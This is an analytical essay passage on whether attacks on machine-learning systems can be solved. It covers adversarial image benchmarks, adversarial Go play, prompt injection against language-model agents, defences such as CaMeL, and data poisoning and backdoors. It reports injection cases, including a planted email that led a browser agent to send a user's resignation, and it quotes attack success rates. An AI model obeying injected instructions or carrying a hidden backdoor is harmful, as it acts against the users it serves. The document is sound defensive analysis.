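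Croce and Hein responded in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Talluri reports that when they tested more than 50 defended models with it, robust accuracy was lower than before in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *RobustBench*, the software documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the leaderboard generally excludes defences that use randomness or hide the slope of the loss. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and it ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

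The earlier tests could greatly overstate robustness. Four defended networks at the bottom of the leaderboard, two of them published at leading conferences, have a clean accuracy of about 90 percent but a robust accuracy below 2 percent. AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. One network from 2021 had a robust accuracy of 71.3 percent under AutoAttack, which fell to 64.2 percent when testers added adversarial examples made for a related network.

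### The record on CIFAR-10

The table gives the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for each year in which the record rose, measured against attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

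An ordinary network on the same list has 94.8 percent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The record rose by 15 points in its first year and by 14 points over the next five. Much of the later gain came with more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, but the 2023 record-holder also trained on 50 million artificial ones and the 2024 record-holder on 300 million. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robustness can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy.

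Some publications give the record as 75.28 percent, which is the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse. MeanSparse adds a filter to the 2024 record-holder after training, and the resulting network has a clean accuracy of 93.6 percent. An attack adapted to the filter reduced the score to 73.10 percent, slightly below the 73.71 percent of the network without the filter. The filter therefore seems to have obstructed the standard attack without making the network more robust.

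The leaderboard listed no better network in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 network first. Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. Croce and colleagues list a best result of 42.7 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, and 59.7 percent on ImageNet, even though the attacker may change each number in the image by only 4 grey levels.

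### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, which hides how much clean accuracy the robust networks lose. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy in percentage points. In the second row, the limit applies to the overall length of the change instead of to each number separately.

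| Images and limit | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

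Comparing similar designs gives a better measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, since the best ordinary models often have newer designs. But the comparison is approximate, because for about half of the models Bunzel found no published result for exactly the same design and used a related one. The large loss on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to a shortage of examples, as CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

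Some of the loss in clean accuracy has proved avoidable. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6 percent, 25 points below the best ordinary model of that year. By 2024 the average was 77.4 percent and the gap had shrunk to 14 points. On CIFAR-10, a system that combines an ordinary network with a robust one reaches 95.2 percent clean accuracy and 69.7 percent robust accuracy. Theorists have constructed tasks in which some loss is unavoidable, but we can't tell from these figures whether classifying photographs is one of them.

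### A forecast and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the 2024 record-holder, also tried to predict how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted a formula to the results. With N parameters and D training pictures, the predicted loss after an attack is

A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. A, B, α, β and E come from the fit, and B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial pictures. Such formulas, called scaling laws, let developers choose the best combination of network size and data for a given computing budget. One network chosen this way beat the previous record by about one point with the same computation and less than a third of the parameters.

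In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent even with perfect artificial training images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Training the record-holding network took a little over 10²¹. The forecast extrapolates to about four billion times the computation of the largest training run it is based on. It also covers only one training method and one family of networks, so a better method would change it.

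To learn why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the picture no longer fitted its original label. Some had become too unclear to classify. In 39 percent of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

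Assuming people can classify every picture that the network got right, their estimated average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.5 percent. A perfect score is the wrong goal for this benchmark because a classifier could reach it only by giving some pictures labels that people would reject. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent. Most of the gap remains, so the invalid pictures don't account for most of the network's brittleness.

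The human score of 90.5 percent is a rough estimate, because the study had only three participants, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than their eyesight. The share of invalid pictures probably also depends on the network, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people can see. The close match with the forecast of 90 percent may therefore be partly a coincidence.

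### Certificates

A better attack may lower any measured robust accuracy, but a certificate proves that no attack within a stated set can succeed. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, is the leading method for certifying large networks. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often.

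Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Then no change to the input with a length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

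In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the input. Changing the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r, and some copies may cross into a region with a different label. The winning label loses the most copies when the boundary between the regions is flat and at right angles to the movement, which follows from the same kind of fact about half-spaces that Shafahi and colleagues used. Even then, its share falls only from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, a change of length 1 lowers the share from 99 percent to no lower than 63 percent, so the label still wins. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size.

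A developer can only estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius at 99.9 percent confidence is about 1.9 for noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. The noise also hides much of the picture, which lowers accuracy. A radius that sounds large may allow only a small change to each pixel. A radius of 1.16 allows a change of about 5 grey levels to every number in a CIFAR-10 picture, but covering all changes of up to 8 levels would take a radius of 1.74. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5. That radius allows a change of a third of a grey level if the attacker spreads it evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

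Formal verification analyses the network itself. If a solver fixes whether each ReLU unit passes its input on or outputs zero, the network becomes a linear function, and the solver can check whether any allowed input makes it break a stated rule. The number of combinations of these settings doubles with each unit, so the solver has to rule out many at once.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues applied this method to ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft. It consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, and every network receives just five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. For most of the networks, they proved that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input that made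 a network break another rule they tested.

The method is much harder to use on photographs. RobustBench includes one network trained for verification, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent at 8 grey levels. The strongest known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64 percent, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures withstand the attack without being proven robust. But its clean accuracy is 44.7 percent, less than half that of the record-holder.

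A certificate for a picture shows only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may be wrong throughout the certified region. Engineers could write rules for the right answer for ACAS Xu, but they can't do that for recognising pedestrians. The checking software may also be faulty, and Talluri mentions a study that found bugs in three established verification programs. Above all, a certificate gives no information about changes outside its stated set.

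### Changes outside the assumed set

Training a network against one kind of change can make it worse at handling another. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network got 74.4 percent right, while three networks adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes got between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of natural damage.

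However, an attacker can choose the least favourable example. Talluri describes experiments by Dai and colleagues, who attacked 16 defended models in nine ways at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack on each model, accuracy was worse than random guessing.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on visible changes such as coloured geometric patterns, added objects, blur and unusual artistic styles. On average, models with ten times as much training data were fooled about 3 percentage points less often, and models with ten times as many parameters about 13 points less often. The separate effects are uncertain because larger models tended to have more data. The best model, DINOv2-G, still misclassified 10.3 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly before the change. Every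 model faced the same changes, so an attacker who searched for each model's weak points would do better.

Six volunteers classified more than 93 percent of the pictures correctly even when one of the hardest patterns was at its strongest, while the accuracy of several models dropped sharply at its weakest setting. Training on such patterns helped a ResNet-50 network resist patterns with new shapes, but not patterns in new colours.

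Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest why the weakness is so persistent. They started with random noise and altered it until a network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. If the pictures a network classifies as cats are this widely spread, some of them will lie close to any photograph of a dog.

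Among 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have a narrower spread, but even the most robust confidently accepted many pictures that people would not. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. Some of the spread probably comes from the method, because pictures that start as random noise and change only slightly will still vary in nearly every direction.

### Superhuman Go programs

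Go avoids two weaknesses of the image benchmarks. The rules determine the winner, so there are no invalid labels, and the attacker may make any legal move, so researchers don't have to define a perturbation set. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves won.

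An adversarial program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it loses to human amateurs. Its main strategy is to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, so keeping a program secret would not be a complete defence.

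Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, with these results:

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of finding an attack and retraining | 81% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78% |

More search before each move makes KataGo harder to beat. The defences worked against some older attacks, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring strategy. Retraining had evidently taught the program to handle particular versions of it but not the general principle, which a human player grasps after seeing it once or twice.

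### A ceiling, slow progress or a poorly chosen target?

The ceiling on robust accuracy near 90 percent on CIFAR-10 comes largely from the benchmark. It appears when the test counts pictures that no longer fit their labels, so it isn't evidence that a robust classifier can't exist. The record is still well below that ceiling.

Defences have improved slowly. The share of test pictures on which the best network fails under attack fell from 56 percent in 2018 to 26 percent in 2024. At the pace of the last five of those years, it would have reached 10 percent around 2030, but it has not fallen since 2024. This stall may mean that adversarial training is close to the limit of what affordable computation can achieve, as Bartoldson and colleagues predicted. It may also mean that researchers have moved on from an old benchmark to other systems, such as language models.

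Resistance to small pixel changes is a poor target in one important respect, because a high score is weak evidence that a network can handle fog, coloured patterns or anything else an attacker might try. Testing against a wider range of changes would probably make networks look more brittle. The results from Go support this view, since the failures persisted there with no artificial limit on the attacker.

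All of this is good evidence for the weakest of the four claims of permanence, that no known method has produced a robust classifier, but it is little evidence for or against the other three. A network that resisted kinds of attack it wasn't trained on would be a stronger sign that brittleness is temporary than a few more points on CIFAR-10.

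## Language models and the missing boundary between instructions and data

Attackers can often mislead a language model just by writing to it, without having to work out pixel changes as they would to fool an image classifier. Developers now connect language models to email accounts, web browsers and code repositories so they can act for a user. These systems, called agents, read a lot of text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in this material that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's agent to approve the candidate. The model reads the sentence correctly and then obeys it, whereas a classifier fooled by stickers on a stop sign misreads the sign.

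### Why a database can keep them apart

Databases once had a similar problem. A website that looks up a customer sends its database a command in SQL, the standard language for such requests. Many early websites built the command by pasting the visitor's input into the middle of it. The database then read the whole string as code, so a visitor could type characters that ended the customer's name and began a new command. This attack, called SQL injection, let outsiders copy or alter entire databases.

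The remedy is the parameterised query. The website sends the command with a blank where the name will go. The database works out which steps to perform, then treats the visitor's input only as a value to compare with the names on file. The steps are already fixed by then, so the input cannot add any.

A language model does not process instructions separately from data. Software splits the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and joins them into one sequence. The network then calculates a probability for each possible next token, and any earlier token can affect the result. Developers mark the parts of the sequence, for instance with special tokens that show where a document begins, and ordinary software can stop outsiders from forging these marks. But the marks are more input to the same calculation. The network has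 learned from examples to ignore commands inside documents, but nothing in its design makes it do so every time.

### Two predictions from December 2025

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, because language models have no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He compares the model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into misusing its special powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should expect some of the risk to remain.

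David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and giving a model no more power than the person whose text it reads. Filters that look for known phrases are weak because attackers can reword a command endlessly. Developers should log failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C worries that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, when many websites already relied on vulnerable databases.

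OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) appeared two weeks later. It concerns an agent that operates a web browser, and it compares prompt injection to scams that target people, which are also "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks rarer and more expensive by finding them before outsiders do:

1. A language model that OpenAI trained by trial and error to write injections proposes one.
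2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this record to improve the injection, and repeats the process several times.
4. Developers retrain the agent on the attacks that work, and adjust the monitoring and other safeguards around it.

In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all users. OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out of accounts the agent doesn't need, check actions before confirming them, and give narrow instructions.

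Neither publication proves its prediction. The missing boundary explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an injected command, but it doesn't set a minimum rate at which models will obey one. People also receive instructions and information through the same eyes and ears, yet a competent secretary who opens a stranger's letter demanding money doesn't usually pay. A network might learn to be at least as careful. So the two predictions are closest to the weakest claim of permanence, that no known method works, though the missing boundary is a good reason to doubt that training alone will ever provide a guarantee.

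The right boundary is also harder to define for an agent than for a database. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents sometimes need to be influenced by outside text. Tool documentation, for example, comes from outside and is meant to change how the agent uses the tool, so an agent that ignored all instructions in documents couldn't follow it. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, which depends on what they mean as well as where they came from.

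### A theorem about defences that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that one type of defence can't be complete. The defence is a wrapper D, a function that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. The theorem has four main premises:

- *Connected prompts.* The space of possible prompts is all in one piece, with no gaps that divide it.
- *A continuous score.* A number f(x) measures how badly the model behaves on prompt x, and small changes to x change it only slightly. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, those above it are unsafe, and there are some of each.
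- *A continuous defence.* Similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- *Preserved usefulness.* The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.

Therefore, some prompt z scores exactly τ and the wrapper leaves it unchanged too. So the wrapper can't bring every score below τ.

To see why, suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that f(x) = x, and that τ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. The same reasoning applies in a general connected space, where safe prompts come arbitrarily close to some prompt on the threshold.

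Every premise is needed, because dropping any one of them allows a wrapper that makes every prompt safe. A wrapper that sends all numbers from 0.5 upwards to 0 does this, but it is discontinuous. One that replaces every prompt with the same harmless prompt is continuous but useless. If 0 and 1 are the only prompts, sending both to 0 makes everything safe and satisfies every other premise. A computer has checked the proof, so the only open question is whether real systems satisfy the premises.

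Text does not fit the theorem's assumptions well. Prompts are separate strings of characters with nothing halfway between one and the next, so they resemble the example with two prompts more than the line from 0 to 1. Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. That is true, but the prompt z that the theorem then gives may lie between texts, so nobody could type it. Continuity is also an odd requirement for a defence. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, so a good defence should sometimes treat two very similar texts quite differently. Many real filters do this by blocking one prompt and passing a very similar one. The theorem doesn't cover these filters, better training, new network designs or checks on the model's output.

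A second version of the theorem does not require continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and never gives two prompts the same rewrite, every unsafe prompt stays unsafe. If it rewrote an unsafe prompt u as a safe prompt v, then u and v would have the same rewrite, because v is left unchanged. But a defence doesn't need to keep unsafe prompts distinct from safe ones after rewriting. It can deal with unsafe prompts by rewriting them all as one harmless prompt, although any attacks then have to be recorded before the rewriting.

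The failures that the basic theorem predicts also need not be harmful. The prompt z sits exactly on the threshold, and if the developers set τ low enough, the model may respond to z with nothing worse than a polite refusal. A stronger result shows that some prompts remain above the threshold, under an extra condition. Suppose that the wrapper stretches distances between prompts by a factor of at most K, and that its rewriting changes the score by at most ℓ per unit of distance. If the score rises from z faster than

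ℓ × (K + 1)

per unit of distance in some direction, the wrapper leaves a whole region of prompts unsafe. The condition can't hold if ℓ equals the steepest slope of the score anywhere, so a wrapper that lowers the score that steeply escapes the result.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. They mapped prompts by how indirect the request was and how much authority it claimed, and found 66 of the map's 82 cells unsafe. A smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of improvement left 68 cells unsafe on a smoothed version of the map. The theorem had predicted three of those. Wrappers that could jump left 55 cells unsafe with jumps of one cell, three with jumps of five cells, and none with jumps of eight. These results show how much the impossibility depends on continuity, but the wrappers aren't working defences, because they only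 moved points on a map and didn't rewrite any text.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, a prompt filter much weaker than the model itself cannot block every harmful prompt.

### How often attacks succeed

Better evidence about failure rates comes from system cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on several models. For Anthropic's models, the Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 results from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 results from a later report in The Decoder. The last row comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Gray Swan is a security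 firm.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | – | 5.5% within 15 |
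| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | – | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, instructions hidden in content | 3.77% | – |

Most of these rows come from different tests, so the table isn't a history of progress. The two rows for Gray Swan's general test are comparable, and they show that the attack success rate fell by almost two thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, although 129 is too few to rule out a success rate of one or two percent. Newer models seem to have improved further. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

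Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in one coding test, but when it used a graphical interface, attacks usually succeeded before the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. But coding isn't always safe. VentureBeat reports that in another coding test, an attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them.

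An attack's success also depends on its source. When OpenAI's automated attacker acted as the user, it overrode GPT-5.6 Sol's higher-priority instructions only about 0.05 percent of the time. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files succeeded about 75 times as often. TechRepublic adds that these rates come from OpenAI's tests and don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use. As with image classifiers, a better attack could raise them.

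Some published figures also reflect safeguards outside the network. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 together with a classifier that can block a request and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Testing the whole system is sensible because that is what users will interact with, but it makes a low rate of successful attacks weaker evidence that the network itself has learned to tell instructions from data.

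### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's next, while text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. One way to teach this is to insert commands into documents and train the model to act as it would have on the clean versions. A chatbot can simply refuse a harmful request from a user, but an agent that finds an injected command in an email still has to finish the user's task using the rest of the email.

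The choice of training attacks makes a large difference. *SecPO* (2026) compares its model, which was trained on both weak and strong attacks, with one from an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, which was trained only on weak attacks. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest hijacking rate was 94.0 percent for the earlier model and 13.3 percent for the new one.

Finding more attacks doesn't always help, though. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents retrained on a bigger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The experiment is in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three new kinds of attack.

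| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in practice | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked after retraining, by the strongest new attack | 47.5% | 27.5% |

"Easier to hijack" here compares the two retrained copies with each other. The final test used 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the original model, so retraining had probably made both copies harder to hijack. The gap between them is only eight tasks (19 against 11) and could be due to chance, but Zorz notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried.

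He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in new words. Both attackers had a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters. Retraining on thousands of rewordings may therefore repair only a few weaknesses, as retraining did for the Go program KataGo.

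Their own system gives the attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new technique, and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, prewritten attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers that repeatedly rewrote their injections, over about 250 tries, hijacked between 0 and 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. The retrained agent also completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original agent's 61.86 percent. At least on this benchmark, then, an agent can become more robust to injection without becoming less useful, whereas robust image classifiers nearly always lose some accuracy on unaltered images.

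### Enforcing the boundary outside the model

Training makes the model less likely to confuse instructions and data. Another approach arranges the system so that the confusion can't change what the system does. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a plumber:

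1. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs information from the invoice, a "quarantined" model reads the invoice and supplies it. This model has no tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
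4. The software records where each value came from, and before the payment it checks a fixed rule, for example that money may go only to accounts the user has approved.

A command hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the invoice. This restores the main advantage of a parameterised query. The invoice can still contain a false amount or account number, so the protection also depends on the rule in the last step.

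On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. In exchange for the lower completion rate, CaMeL provides a guarantee about the actions that its rules cover. Microsoft's FIDES works on a related principle. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it controls the flow of information through an agent to block hidden instructions deterministically, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

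Such designs fit some jobs much better than others. If a user writes "do whatever my manager asks in her latest email", the privileged model can't plan the steps without knowing what the email says. Someone also has to write the rules, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains why this is difficult for agents that operate a browser. Their actions are clicks and keystrokes, and a rule such as "never pay a stranger" is hard to express in those terms.

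### A flaw in networks or in how people use them?

CaMeL uses the same kind of network as an unprotected agent, but a hidden command can't rewrite its plan. The missing boundary is therefore mainly a fault in how developers use language models. They put commands and documents into one model and let its output trigger actions. A spam filter built from the same network also reads hostile text. An attacker may get it to mislabel a message but can't make it send money, because it has no way to do so.

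The mislabelled message is a failure of the network itself, at least for networks trained so far. A quarantined model can still misjudge what a document says, just as an image classifier can mistake a dog for a cat, and an outside boundary only limits the consequences. That may be enough for tasks with a predictable plan, but people also want agents that can read their post and decide what to do about it. No one can fix the plan for such tasks in advance, so security depends on the model's judgement about which instructions to follow. For these tasks, the two predictions of December 2025 still stand if "solved" means a guarantee, but the measured rates show that failures can become much rarer without one.

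## Trust: poisoned data, hidden backdoors and what a user can check

A language model learns which instructions to follow during training, and few of the people who rely on the model can inspect that training. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network doesn't see the images it was trained on. The seller may have bought those images elsewhere, or started from a network that another company trained. The trust premise is that users depend on data, suppliers and training runs they can't fully check, so they can't confirm that a network is free of hidden faults.

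A network's faults may be deliberate. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, put into a model during training, that a chosen input (the trigger) sets off. Outsiders can try to create one by poisoning the data, and a dishonest supplier can build one in directly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a company to train a network for loan decisions. The bank tests the network on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor that approves any application with a slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this secret to applicants. The bank's test misses the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the change.

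### The case against secure large models

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that developers can't make large models secure against poisoning without a big loss of accuracy. Their argument has five steps:

1. Accurate large models need more text than trustworthy sources can supply. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all the world's books about 10 trillion, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce 1,000 trillion words in a decade.
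2. Some of the people who supply this text are malicious or don't exist. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.
3. Honest people write very different things. They disagree about politics, vaccines and the greatest tennis player of all time, so a fake user's text doesn't stand out.
4. Learning securely from such data is at least as hard as estimating the average of numbers that people send in, when some of the senders are fake.
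5. No method can estimate that average accurately.

### Why the average has an error that no method can remove

Suppose 1,000 people each send in one number, and ten of the numbers are fake. The list contains 980 zeros, ten 10s and ten −10s. If the −10s are fake, the mean of the 990 genuine numbers is 100/990, or about 0.1. If the 10s are fake, the genuine mean is about −0.1. The list is the same in both cases, so any method of estimating the genuine mean must return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong by 0.1 or more in at least one of them.

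The honest numbers have a standard deviation of 1 in either case. In general, if a share q of the data may be fake and the honest data have a standard deviation of s, the same example gives an unavoidable error of

s × √(q / (1 − 2q)),

which is about s√q when q is small. With q at 1 percent, the error is about 0.1 s. Asking a million people instead of a thousand doesn't help if 1 percent of them are still fake. Removing fakes does help, but slowly, because cutting their share by a factor of a hundred reduces the error only tenfold.

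El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a similar bound for vectors, which are lists of numbers. If f of N users are fake and no user's vector is longer than Δ, the unavoidable error is f/(N − f) × Δ. In the example, Δ is 10, which again gives 0.1. For a model with a trillion parameters and one fake user in a thousand, they calculate that the squared error is at least about a million. This figure is large because it assumes vectors up to a million units long and squares the error. Before squaring, the minimum error is about 1,000 units, a thousandth of the longest vector's length.

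The bound also depends on honest users disagreeing. If they all send the same number, s is zero and a majority vote recovers that number. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be made secure when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They also say that different people usually give an image the same label. The argument is therefore much weaker for a network that recognises pedestrians than for a chatbot that answers questions about politics.

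### From an average to a whole model

The weakest step in the argument is the one from averages to models, but there are two reasons to believe it. First, each training example yields a vector of suggested changes to the parameters, and the algorithm averages these vectors. Second, estimating a mean is itself a learning problem, because the mean is the answer with the smallest total squared error. A method that could learn anything securely could therefore estimate means securely, which is impossible.

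But this proves only that no method is secure for every learning problem, and a particular problem may be much easier. A poisoner can also usually send the training algorithm only examples, not arbitrary vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that poisoned examples can do as much damage as arbitrary vectors, but it covers only linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model. The proof assumes that the loss is convex (roughly, that it has a single valley), and a neural network's loss is not convex.

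The average of what honest people write is also a doubtful target. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that real people write hate speech and misinformation too. Developers train chatbots further on answers they have selected, so a small shift in the average of the raw text needn't make the finished model wrong. The argument is a good reason not to rely on unfiltered public text to settle disputed questions, but it doesn't show that every accurate large model must be insecure.

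In another respect, the comparison with an average understates the danger. An attacker may want to change only the model's answers to inputs that contain a certain phrase. If nobody else uses the phrase, the attacker has written every training example that contains it, even though those examples are a tiny share of the data. Large networks are also good at memorising rare examples.

### The experiment with 250 documents

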